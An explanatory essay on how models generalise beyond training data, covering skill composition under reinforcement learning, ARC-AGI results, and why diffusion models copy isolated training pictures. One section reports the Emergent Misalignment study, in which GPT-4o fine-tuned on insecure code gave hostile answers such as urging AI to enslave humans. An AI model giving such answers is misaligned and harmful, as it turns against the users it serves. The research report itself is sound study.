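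Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could apply this arithmetic to problems in a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed when the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the original training data. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the original training examples in that setting had only two operations.

Experiments on combining skills have had differing results on how much a model needs to start with. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could take a model from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if its earlier training had included some two-part examples. Without them the model did not improve, even though it had all the separate skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned individual mathematical skills well but usually failed to combine them, and accuracy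 stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes that the outcome depends on whether the model produces any complete solutions during practice. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some could perform every step reliably but still failed to improve, because they never put the steps together and so never earned a reward. A modest number of worked combinations was enough for them to start improving. This could explain the conflicting results on combinations withheld from earlier training. Models could learn them in a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, which Qu discusses, but not in *Select and Improve*.

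Once a model succeeds at some combinations, practice can help it succeed at others. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Training on pairs raised a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models then solved larger problems and used arrangements of operations they had not used in training, though some arrangements remained difficult.

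Each round makes slightly harder problems solvable, so after many rounds a model could solve problems much harder than those it could solve at the start. The initial answer coverage would then limit the first round more than the final result. But the experiments used small or mid-sized models, so they don't show how far this process went in the training of Claude or GPT-6.

### General procedures

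A model can solve a problem it hasn't seen if its training documents taught it a method that applies. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for evidence of this in two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They estimated how much each document in a sample of the training data affected the models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems.

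Answers to different factual questions depended on mostly different documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For mathematics, the same documents tended to influence many problems of the same type. They rarely contained the answer, but often showed how to calculate it with a formula or a program. This may help explain why the number of relevant documents predicts factual accuracy so well, and why a model can apply a method to numbers that no document combined.

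The influence estimates are approximations, the models are old, and calculating the slope of a line is much easier than research mathematics. In Li and Webb's later experiments, varied training data produced abstract rules that worked on new symbols. These experiments are stronger evidence that such learning is possible, because Li and Webb changed both the training data and the models' internal values.

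GPT-6 Astra, a current model, seems to use a general procedure to solve ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Blindly trying moves would have taken many more actions, so searching within the game can't be the main reason it succeeded. It may still have considered many possibilities in its reasoning before each move.

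The rules of each game were new to the model, but exploring, taking notes and planning were probably not. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but wrote that the key question is how robust this ability is.

### Wider training data

Tasks that look new to people may also be familiar to a model because developers have added similar ones to its training. Developers can generate many synthetic problems, as in *Composition-RL*, and let models practise in simulated environments. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising tasks that combine skills also improves the individual skills, but practising the skills separately may not teach a model to combine them. It recommends training on multi-step problems with checkable results. In Zhang and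 colleagues' experiments, an extra stage of training on problems at the edge of a model's ability raised performance on the hardest problems by 10.8% compared with reinforcement learning alone, using the same amount of computing.

There is some evidence that this affected earlier versions of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize (2025) found signs of ARC data in models' training, and linked the success of reasoning models to having both relevant knowledge and feedback that they can check. ARC-AGI-2 uses fixed visual puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 requires players to explore. Models that did well on the older test often did very badly on the newer one:

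| Model and month of listing, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6, September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November | 81.7% | 2.6% |

This pattern would make sense if developers had trained heavily on fixed puzzles and only some had moved on to interactive games, but low scores can have other causes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on these games, although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Keeping its reasoning between moves and condensing long histories tripled its score, and it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level.

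The model's weights were the same in both cases, so a lack of similar training data can't explain that part of the gap. The settings also gave the model no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, considers it fair to use general settings available to any customer, but not setups designed for the benchmark.

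### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on questions almost unrelated to that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

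The fine-tuning data contained no examples near these questions, so local coverage can't explain the change. In another version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model did not become hostile even though the code was equally insecure. The model apparently generalised something broader than the habit of writing bad code, such as a willingness to harm the user, which it had probably learned to represent from its earlier training.

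We therefore can't judge the effect of training examples only by their similarity to a new input. A small data set can change behaviour broadly by strengthening a general tendency that the model learned in earlier training. However, a tendency may generalise more easily than a skill. The models in *OMEGA* usually couldn't combine two skills even after learning both, so the experiment with insecure code only weakly supports the idea that practice in one area of mathematics produces discoveries in another.

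### Easy questions and research judgement

Large models still make mistakes on easy tasks, which suggests that they have not become generally reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, contains 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions some model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

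Search can hide this unreliability. A model that is right 97% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten independent tries, but has only a 74% chance of being right on all ten. Mathematicians with a proof checker need only one success, while someone who relies on a model every day needs nearly every answer to be right. The exam may overstate the problem for typical use, since its design started from known failures.

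Models are also weak at judging research, because no program can mark the answer immediately. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

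With 92 pairs, random guessing has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so even the 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. The experts' opinions are also an imperfect measure of which proposal is better. Still, if the ability of models that help prove famous conjectures extended evenly to all research, they should have done clearly better.

Mathematical writing may show a similar gap. In August, Alpöge announced a result about the six-dimensional sphere in a nearly 100-page paper written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written", which a proof checker would not detect. These cases suggest that checkable feedback matters a great deal, either during training or when the model is used. Marcus likewise expects GPT-6 Astra to perform best where answers can be verified.

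### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could measure answer coverage before training and then see what training changes. Qu suggests sampling many complete solutions from the original model and testing each required step separately. If the model already solves a problem occasionally, reinforcement learning should mainly raise its success on the first attempt. If it can do every step but never solves the whole problem, a rise in pass@k at large k would mean that it had learned to combine the steps. If it can't do some of the steps, training should fail until someone adds suitable data. Qu warns that a model may solve a problem using other steps, so failing the chosen ones doesn't prove that it can't solve the problem.

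Researchers could test whether a model has learned a general procedure by removing documents that demonstrate the method from its training data, keeping a similar number of documents about the same subject, and retraining it. If the model relies on a general procedure, its performance should drop across the whole class of problems. If removing a few close matches to each test problem caused most of the drop, the model would depend more on local coverage.

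A developer could run a version of the storm-removal experiment by training one model with interactive puzzle games and another without them, using the same amount of computing. Both would then be tested on ARC-AGI-3 with the same memory settings. If the model trained without the games did nearly as well, specific practice could not be the main cause of the other model's score. Companies rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to make this comparison.

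For the Riemann hypothesis, Claude's late suggestion would be the most informative step to test. Anthropic could return the same model to that point in the argument, without the suggestion or any later hints, and sample thousands of continuations. If the idea appeared in one of every few hundred, search among steps with reasonable answer coverage could plausibly explain it. If it almost never appeared, the next check would be whether the earlier conversation had led the model to it. A model trained after November 2026 would be unsuitable, because the proof could be in its training data.

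## Why does an image generator copy training examples where data are thin?

A diffusion model learns by removing noise from its training pictures. A network that did this perfectly could only generate pictures from its training set. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that any originality in such a model's output must come from a failure to reach its training objective. Real networks do fall short in ways that produce new pictures, but less reliably where training pictures are few and isolated.

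### The perfect solution only copies

During training, the network receives only x, a training picture with added noise of standard deviation σ. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the original picture, since subtracting one from x gives the other. Many training pictures could have been the original. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all of them, weighted by how probable each one is given x. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, write this perfect denoiser as

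m(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_P x_P,

where x₁ to x_P are the training pictures. The weights add up to 1, and each wᵢ is proportional to exp(−dᵢ²/2σ²), where dᵢ is the distance from x to picture xᵢ.

For example, take two training pictures of one pixel each, with values 0 and 1, and a noisy value of 0.4. If σ is 1, the weights are 52.5% and 47.5%, and the best guess is the weighted average of the two pictures, 0.475. If σ is 0.1, the nearer picture gets 99.995% of the weight, so the best guess is almost exactly 0.

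As the noise falls during generation, a perfect denoiser first pulls the image being generated, x, towards a blend of the whole training set and finally towards a single training picture. Kamb and Ganguli describe this as a feedback loop. Once x is slightly closer to one training picture than to the others, that picture gets more weight in the blend and pulls x closer, which raises its weight again, until x is a copy of it.

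At noise level σ, the perfect denoiser has in effect learned a distribution with a bell-shaped bump of width σ centred on each training picture. This is a kernel density estimate with bandwidth σ. When the bumps are wide enough to overlap, they fill the space between neighbouring pictures. As the noise approaches zero, the bumps shrink to points, until all the probability lies on the training pictures.

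### How many training pictures a region needs

Merger and Goldt turned this into a rule about particular regions. They simplified each bump to a ball with constant height within a radius h and zero height outside it, so the estimate at any point is proportional to the number of training pictures within h of that point. If there are none, the estimate is zero. With P training pictures and a local coverage of p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^P.

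| Local coverage | Chance of no neighbours, 1,000 training pictures | Chance of no neighbours, 50,000 training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00004 | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| 0.001% | 0.99 | 0.61 |

A model trained on 1,000 pictures could therefore have many examples to blend in a dense region and none to blend in a sparse one. The sparse region still has some probability, but all of it is concentrated on the few training pictures there, so generation that enters the region ends at one of them.

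The boundary becomes sharp in spaces of many dimensions. Write the number of training pictures as P = e^(αN), where N is the number of dimensions, and the local coverage as p = e^(νN). The number ν is the logarithm of the local coverage divided by N, so it is never above zero. The expected number of neighbours is then

P × p = e^((α + ν)N).

As N increases, the expected number of neighbours grows without limit if ν is greater than −α and shrinks towards zero if ν is less than −α. Merger and Goldt prove that a point is in the copying regime when ν < −α. With α = 0.1 and 100 dimensions, a point with ν = −0.09 has 2.7 expected neighbours and a point with ν = −0.11 has 0.37. In 1,000 dimensions, the same values of ν give about 22,000 and 0.00005. If a region contains several classes of picture, the regime depends on the class with the highest local coverage.

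Nobody has a data set as large as this limit assumes. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so α = 0.1 would require about 10¹³³ pictures. The usual training set has 50,000, which gives α = 0.0035. Merger and Goldt did not estimate the threshold for real pictures. They tested only the prediction that models should copy isolated pictures more.

### Do models copy isolated pictures more?

Merger and Goldt trained diffusion models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, starting with 1,000 pictures, and generated 4,000 new pictures from each model. For every generated picture, they measured the distance d₁ to the nearest training picture and d₂ to the second nearest. The "dominance" of the nearest picture is log(d₂/d₁). It is zero if both are equally far away and 1.1 if the second is three times as far. A ratio of three is a common threshold for calling a generated picture a copy.

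Dominance and the rate of copying were both higher where the training data around the nearest picture were sparser. When Merger and Goldt replaced the generated pictures with real photographs that the model had not trained on, dominance hardly depended on sparsity, so the distances between natural pictures don't explain the trend on their own. Copying fell as the training set grew, but lasted longest around the most isolated pictures. Results were similar for small greyscale versions of the portraits in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

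Classes differed in the same way. The models copied trucks and cars, the more spread-out classes, more than airplanes and ships. They also copied portraits with hats more than portraits without, which vary less. In an equal mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits, the digits were closer together and the models copied them less.

The measure of copying probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because an equally close reproduction is more likely to count as a copy when the training picture is isolated. Suppose a model reproduces two training pictures, each at a distance of 2 from the original. The one whose original has its nearest neighbour at a distance of 5 has a d₁/d₂ of about 0.4 and doesn't count as a copy, while the one whose original has its nearest neighbour at a distance of 10 has a ratio of about 0.2 and does. Comparing with unseen photographs can't fully correct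 for this, because they are rarely so close to a training picture. Isolated pictures may also differ in other ways, such as having stronger colours, so adding neighbours to an isolated picture and retraining would test the effect more directly.

Removing a picture and retraining is another way to measure memorisation. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, argued that a model can memorise in regions with little data while it generalises elsewhere. Their score is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives a picture when the picture is in the training set, minus the logarithm when it isn't. With ball-shaped bumps, removing a picture with 100 neighbours lowers the number of bumps covering it from 101 to 100, which gives a score of about 0.01. Removing an isolated picture lowers the number from one to zero, which gives an infinite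 score.

Retraining once for every picture would take too long, so van den Burg and Williams repeatedly split the data into ten parts and trained on nine of them. Their models were variational autoencoders, which compress pictures to a few numbers and rebuild them. On CelebA, pictures to which the model assigned low probabilities were more likely to have high memorisation scores. But more than half of the top-scoring 5% had ordinary probabilities when they were in the training set. One handwritten digit had a log probability of −178 when it was left out and −97, about average for examples of that digit, when it was included.

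This fits the local explanation, since a single example can support all the probability around it. It also means that neither low probability nor visual inspection reliably identifies memorised pictures. Some of the CIFAR-10 photographs with the highest memorisation scores looked unremarkable. The scores were also only weakly related to the results of a nearest-neighbour test, so which pictures count as memorised may depend on the measure.

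### Between copying and variety

A model that has stopped copying does not immediately produce a full range of new pictures. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, predicted a stage in between from the theory of associative memory. An associative memory is a network that stores patterns as low points of an "energy" function. Given a damaged pattern, it moves downhill to a nearby low point, which should be the stored original. A common formula for the energy is

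E(x) = −(1/β) log[exp(−βd₁²) + … + exp(−βd_K²)],

where d₁ to d_K are the distances from x to the K stored patterns. With β = 1/(2σ²), the expression in square brackets is the same sum of bumps that the perfect denoiser learns. Removing noise from a picture then resembles recalling a memory.

If two stored patterns are more than 2σ apart, the energy has a low point near each. If they are closer, the low points merge into one halfway between the patterns, which matches neither. This merged low point is a new picture in an image generator, although in an associative memory it is an error, called a "spurious state".

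Pham and colleagues looked for such states in diffusion models trained on digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and churches, with 38 training set sizes for each collection. Each model generated four times as many pictures as it had trained on. They classed a generated picture as memorised if it was very close to a training picture, and as spurious if it was not but the model had generated nearly the same picture more than once. One spurious picture showed a shirt with a single sleeve, although the training data contained no such shirt.

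As the training set grew, the output changed from mostly copies to mostly pictures that appeared only once. The share of spurious pictures peaked at intermediate sizes. In a simpler experiment, the training data were points on a circle. With two points, the model reproduced both. With nine, it also settled at places on the circle where there was no data, and with 1,000 it covered the whole circle. Pham and colleagues suggest that spurious states also exist in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, but they picked those examples by hand.

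Other kinds of network can make a similar switch. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of 10,000 mostly zero values into two numbers and then restore them. Networks trained on few examples stored individual examples, while those trained on many stored a few of the underlying features. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn reported that the switch came once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data. The rule was less exact for networks that compressed the lists into more than two numbers.

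### Copying arises at medium noise

Real networks can differ greatly from the perfect denoiser even when they copy. Dodson and colleagues trained one diffusion model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and another on 50,000. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. By this test, 92.2% of the pictures from the model trained on 1,000 were copies, and none from the model trained on 50,000 were.

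They then added noise to new photographs and had each model remove it in a single step. At low noise, a perfect denoiser for the 1,000 pictures almost always turned the new photograph into a training picture. The network trained on those pictures almost never did so at very low noise. It copied most often at medium noise, in only about 26% of cases.

To find out which noise levels mattered, Dodson and colleagues switched between the two networks during generation.

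| Network used for most of the generation | Network used at medium noise | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1,000 pictures | Trained on 1,000 pictures | 92.2% |
| Trained on 1,000 pictures | Trained on 50,000 pictures | 0% |
| Trained on 50,000 pictures | Trained on 50,000 pictures | 0% |
| Trained on 50,000 pictures | Trained on 1,000 pictures | 92.2% |

Switching networks only at high noise or only at low noise changed the rate by about one percentage point at most.

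Their explanation starts from the length of the noise, which in N dimensions is almost always close to σ√N. The noisy versions of a training picture therefore form a thin shell around it. Training determines the network's output on these shells but not elsewhere. At low noise the shells are small and separate, and a noisy new photograph falls outside all of them. The network's output there depends on tendencies such as cleaning up small patches of a picture. At high noise the shells overlap and training determines the output well, but the correct output is a blend of many pictures. At medium noise, noisy new photographs often land on the shells while a single training picture still has most of the weight in the correct output, so the network learns to copy.

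The problem is worse for isolated training pictures. Dodson and colleagues prove that a training picture holds nearly all the weight when the noise is below a level proportional to its distance from its nearest neighbour. An isolated picture therefore dominates up to higher noise levels than one in a dense region, and the shells overlap more at those levels.

This explanation led to a way to reduce copying. When a model was trained on 2,000 pictures of cars in the ordinary way, 78.8% of the pictures it generated were copies. Leaving the medium noise levels out of training cut this to 0.7% and improved a standard measure of picture quality. On 1,024 CelebA portraits, leaving out a similar range cut copying from 75% to 9%. The network still has to remove medium noise when it generates a picture, but it does so by generalising from what it learned at the other levels.

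### Training usually stops before copying starts

A large enough network, trained for long enough, would become the perfect denoiser. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long this takes by training models on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale CelebA portraits. Picture quality reached its best after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of portraits. Copying began after about 300 steps per portrait, so a model trained on 1,000 portraits would start to copy after about 300,000 steps, and one trained on 10,000 after about three million. With fewer than about 330 portraits, copying would begin before picture quality reached its best.

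Copying began later with more pictures even when Bonnaire and colleagues used every picture in every step, so that the networks had trained on each one equally often after a given number of steps. Networks usually train on each picture less often when the training set is larger, but this result shows that the difference does not explain the delay.

They explain the delay by the shape of the function that the network has to learn. Its broad shape is nearly the same for any large sample of portraits, while its fine detail depends on exactly which portraits are in the sample. Neural networks generally learn broad shapes first. In a simplified network that Bonnaire and colleagues could analyse mathematically, training for a time t learns a fraction

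1 − e^(−λt)

of each component of the function, in suitable units of time. The number λ is an eigenvalue, as in kernel regression. A component with λ = 1 is 99% complete at t = 5, when a component with λ = 0.01 is only 5% complete and needs a hundred times as long to catch up. The eigenvalues fall into two separate groups. Components with large eigenvalues produce good new pictures, and their learning time doesn't depend on the size of the training set. Components with small eigenvalues produce copies, and their learning time grows in proportion to it.

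Doubling the width of the network halved the training time it needed to make good pictures, and also the time before it started copying. If the training set is large enough compared with the network, the network can't represent the perfect denoiser and shouldn't copy however long it trains. The experiments used networks with 1 to 16 million weights, much smaller than commercial image generators, and a simpler training method than most developers use.

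Merger and Goldt trained every model for a million steps, so the models with larger training sets were probably further from the stage at which copying begins. Some of the decline in copying with larger training sets may therefore come from this difference rather than from better coverage. But training time can't explain why a single model copied isolated pictures more than others, because all its pictures had the same training time.

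Stopping training early may not prevent all memorisation either. In van den Burg and Williams's experiments, some digits already had high memorisation scores before the model's error on new digits began to differ from its error on the training set. These errors are averages over all pictures, so they can hide memorisation that affects only a few.

### Smoothing along the data

The network learns the score, the direction in which the logarithm of the probability rises fastest. Incomplete training roughly amounts to smoothing the perfect solution. Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues showed in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* that smoothing the score has a very different effect from widening the bumps of a kernel density estimate.

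Suppose all the training examples lie on a straight line in a plane. Call the position along the line u and the distance from it v. At noise level σ, every bump contains the same factor exp(−v²/2σ²), because every example has v = 0. The logarithm of the total is therefore

f(u) − v²/2σ²,

where only f depends on the positions of the examples. If we average this logarithm over small random shifts in both directions, f becomes smoother and fills the gaps between neighbouring examples. The other term only changes by a constant, so the probability stays just as close to the line as before. If we average the probability itself, it also spreads away from the line. With σ = 0.1 and shifts of typical size 0.5, the spread around the line stays at 0.1 in one case and grows to 0.51 in the other.

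For pictures, moving along the line could mean turning a face slightly, and moving off it could mean adding static. Smoothing the score would then produce new faces, while widening the bumps would produce noisy copies. The result is exact for flat surfaces, and Farghly and colleagues prove that it holds approximately for curved ones if the smoothing is small compared with the curvature. When they smoothed too much, points that should have lain on a circle no longer did. Different kinds of smoothing also produced different surfaces through the same examples, so the examples alone don't determine what the model generates between them.

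Learning where the surface lies may also be easier than learning how common each picture on it is. Shen, Hsieh and He prove in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* that if the surface is smooth enough, the ability to generate new, realistic examples improves faster with more data than an estimate of the full distribution does. A model could therefore produce convincing new faces but generate some kinds of face too often and others too rarely.

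### Pictures made of patches

A network's architecture can prevent it from learning the perfect denoiser, however long it trains. Kamb and Ganguli studied purely convolutional networks, which apply the same rule at every position and compute each output pixel only from the patch around it. They worked out the best possible denoiser under these two limits. It has the same form as the perfect one, but it compares small patches instead of whole pictures, and it can match a patch to a training patch from any position.

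If a denoiser sets each pixel using only a small patch of the picture, different parts of the result can come from different training pictures. Suppose the training set contains one black picture and one white one. An unrestricted denoiser would produce only those two pictures, but one restricted to patches of three by three pixels can produce any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

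This combines familiar parts, so the training data can cover all of a picture's patches well even if no training picture is close to the whole. A photograph 32 pixels on a side has 1,024 patches, one around each pixel, so 50,000 photographs supply about 51 million. Convolutional networks benefited in the same way when they learned to reproduce their input from a single handwritten 7.

The theory predicts individual pictures. To test it, Kamb and Ganguli first measured from a trained network how large the patches should be at each noise level. They then gave their formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the results pixel by pixel. The best version of the formula had a median r² of about 0.9 or higher on all four data sets they tried, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula also reproduced typical mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches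 are less than about five pixels wide, so the number of legs elsewhere in the picture can't affect what the network draws in each patch.

Many image generators also use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture. For one such network, the patch formula's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the perfect denoiser. Attention often seemed to turn a jumble of patches into a coherent object. If the patches are as large as the whole picture, the formula becomes the perfect denoiser again, so a network that can use the whole picture can make more coherent pictures, but it can also copy training examples.

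### Copying as a loss of freedom

A model can copy the layout of a picture while changing its colours, and comparing pixels may not detect the copying. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines memorisation by local intrinsic dimension, which here means the number of ways a picture can change and still be something the model would generate. This number is zero for an exact copy and small for a picture in which only a few colours can vary.

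The "manifold memorisation hypothesis" distinguishes two causes of copying. In overfitting, the model allows less variation around a picture than the real distribution does, so more data or a better model should help. In other cases the real distribution has little variation around the picture, so even a perfectly accurate model would copy it. This happens when a prompt asks for a specific work, such as Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or when a picture appears many times in the training data.

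Ross and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 100 points, some spread unevenly around a circle and the rest all at its centre. By chance, one point on the circle was far from the others. The model produced near-exact copies of this point, although the real data could vary along the circle there, so the model had overfitted because coverage was thin. It also reproduced the centre point, which was correct because the data there were all at that one point.

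The researchers had to estimate the dimension for real pictures. Copies from two generators trained on CIFAR-10 mostly had lower estimates than the generators' other pictures. The estimates were also mostly lower for 86 training pictures that Stable Diffusion was known to have memorised than for 4,251 others. The estimates overlapped, partly because simple pictures have few ways to vary even when the model hasn't memorised them.

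Even a model trained on a huge collection can have thin coverage for a specific prompt. The prompt restricts the model to the pictures that fit it, and Merger and Goldt point out that this leaves fewer examples to blend. A collection may contain millions of paintings but only a handful with captions close to a particular request.

The two groups seem to disagree about simple pictures. Ross and colleagues found that the training pictures CIFAR-10 generators copied exactly tended to have a low intrinsic dimension, while Merger and Goldt's models copied simple handwritten digits less than photographs. In theory, a low dimension should reduce copying, because the gaps between examples then shrink faster as the data set grows. But van den Burg and Williams note that commonly used data sets contain many near-duplicates, and these also lower the dimension. If near-duplicates explain Ross and colleagues'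 result, the two findings are compatible, because models copy repeated pictures and isolated pictures for different reasons.

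## Are rare or typical examples copied most?

Merger and Goldt found that image generators copied isolated training pictures more often than pictures with close neighbours. This agrees with an older argument that a model has to memorise rare examples to predict well. However, a 2026 experiment found that diffusion models copied typical examples first. Language models seem to recite both rare passages and common phrases.

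### Why memorising rare examples can help

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) set out to explain why image classifiers fit labels that look useless. Their predictions often match the given labels for 95% to 100% of training pictures, including mislabelled ones, but are correct for only 50% to 80% of new pictures. A network can fit a wrong label only by memorising it, and it is not obvious why a network that does this should also predict well.

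Feldman's explanation is that real data have a long tail of small groups that together make up a large share of the whole. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species in many settings, and a training set may contain only one picture of some of them. A learner can't work out that picture's label from the rest of the data. If it memorises the label, it will probably also label new pictures from the same group correctly. How much this helps depends on how common the group is, which the learner can't tell from a single example.

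Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples. A tenth of all data comes from 1,000 uncommon groups, and a hundredth comes from 100,000 extremely rare ones.

| | Uncommon groups | Extremely rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all data in each group | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Groups with exactly one training example | About 368 | About 100 |
| Accuracy gained by memorising those labels | 3.7 points | 0.001 points |

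The last row assumes that the learner gets a group right if it has memorised the group's lone example and wrong otherwise. Memorising none of the 468 lone examples lowers accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. Because the learner cannot distinguish the useful ones from the hundred or so that barely help, it does best to memorise them all. The same reasoning applies to mislabelled examples, as long as a lone example's label is more likely to be right than wrong.

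In general, the cost of not fitting a lone example is the average frequency of the groups that appear exactly once in the training set. Feldman writes this as

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is a group's frequency, n is the number of training examples and E is an average over groups. In the example above, τ is about 0.79/n. For a more realistic tail, he used Zipf's law, under which the second most common item is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 items and 50,000 training examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are alone. A learner that fits none of these has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is itself about 15% with ten equally common classes. (Multiplying 0.47 by 17% gives 8 points, but a guess among ten classes is sometimes right.)

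Some training methods protect privacy by limiting how much any one example can change the model, which also stops it from memorising individual labels. In a comparison Feldman cites, models trained this way scored 98% on handwritten digits and 82.7% on house numbers, while the same models scored 99.2% and 92.8% with ordinary training. Models trained with these privacy methods make most of their mistakes on atypical examples and outliers, as his argument predicts.

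The argument concerns labels, though. A classifier that has memorised the label "penguin" for one odd picture has stored only that label and can't reproduce the picture. Feldman mentions later work proving that, for some kinds of data, an accurate learner must also store information about whole examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether this applies to more typical data sets.

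### Removing memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the long-tail argument on real pictures. Their memorisation score for a training picture is the share of networks that classify it correctly after training on it, minus the share that do so after training without it. Retraining for every picture was impractical, so they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet. About 1,400 networks trained on any given picture, and about 600 did not.

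About 32% of the training pictures scored 0.3 or higher. Removing them lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised pictures were therefore slightly more useful than average. Some were mislabelled or ambiguous rather than just unusual, which probably made the group less useful.

They found more direct evidence in pairs of pictures, where a memorised training picture raised accuracy on a particular test picture by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, which involved about 3% of the test pictures, and most of these test pictures depended on only one training picture. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, had 1,015 pairs. When they removed the training pictures in those pairs, accuracy fell from 72% to 45% on the affected test pictures and hardly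 changed on the others. Feldman's argument predicts this, because a lone example should help mainly with its own group.

The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so they are better evidence of how people collected the data than of long tails. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of those showed similar-looking things in unrelated photographs. Handwritten digits, which vary much less, gave only 35 pairs.

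Memorised rare examples may also help with new combinations. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up the values shown in three pictures of handwritten digits. The training data also included other handwritten characters, each kind appearing only once. Networks that memorised these characters could handle new inputs containing two of them if the architecture processed each picture separately. Networks that processed all three pictures as one did much worse, as did networks with a penalty on large weights that stopped them from memorising.

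### Strings made of common parts

All these experiments used networks that predict labels or numbers, so they don't settle which training examples a generative model will copy. It is also hard to tell how rare a photograph is. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar, so they could calculate each string's probability. The noise consists of random letters instead of static, and the model learns to restore the original letters.

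The grammar starts with one of six symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols. It then replaces each of those with another pair, and so on until the string has 16 letters. Every symbol has four possible replacements, called rules. Each string takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 replacements, so there are 6 × 4¹⁵, or about 6.44 billion, valid strings. The training set contained 20,000 different strings, about three in every million valid ones, so a model that had only learned the grammar would almost never produce a training string by chance.

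To make some strings rarer than others, the researchers used the four rules unequally at one level of the grammar. In one version, this was the second level, where two symbols are replaced, and the rules had probabilities of about 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. A string that uses the most common rule for both symbols is then 16 times as probable as one that uses the rarest rule for both.

The models first learned to produce valid new strings and later began to copy. On average, they copied common strings earlier than rare ones. Chance can't explain this order, because in the version just described, even the most probable string had a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 of appearing among the 100,000 outputs the researchers checked at each stage. The order was the same for models with 25 million and 409 million weights, and when the unequal rules were at the third or fourth level. It disappeared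 when the unequal rules were at the top level. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that diffusion models may not represent the top symbol internally, or that the outputs were checked too infrequently to detect a small effect.

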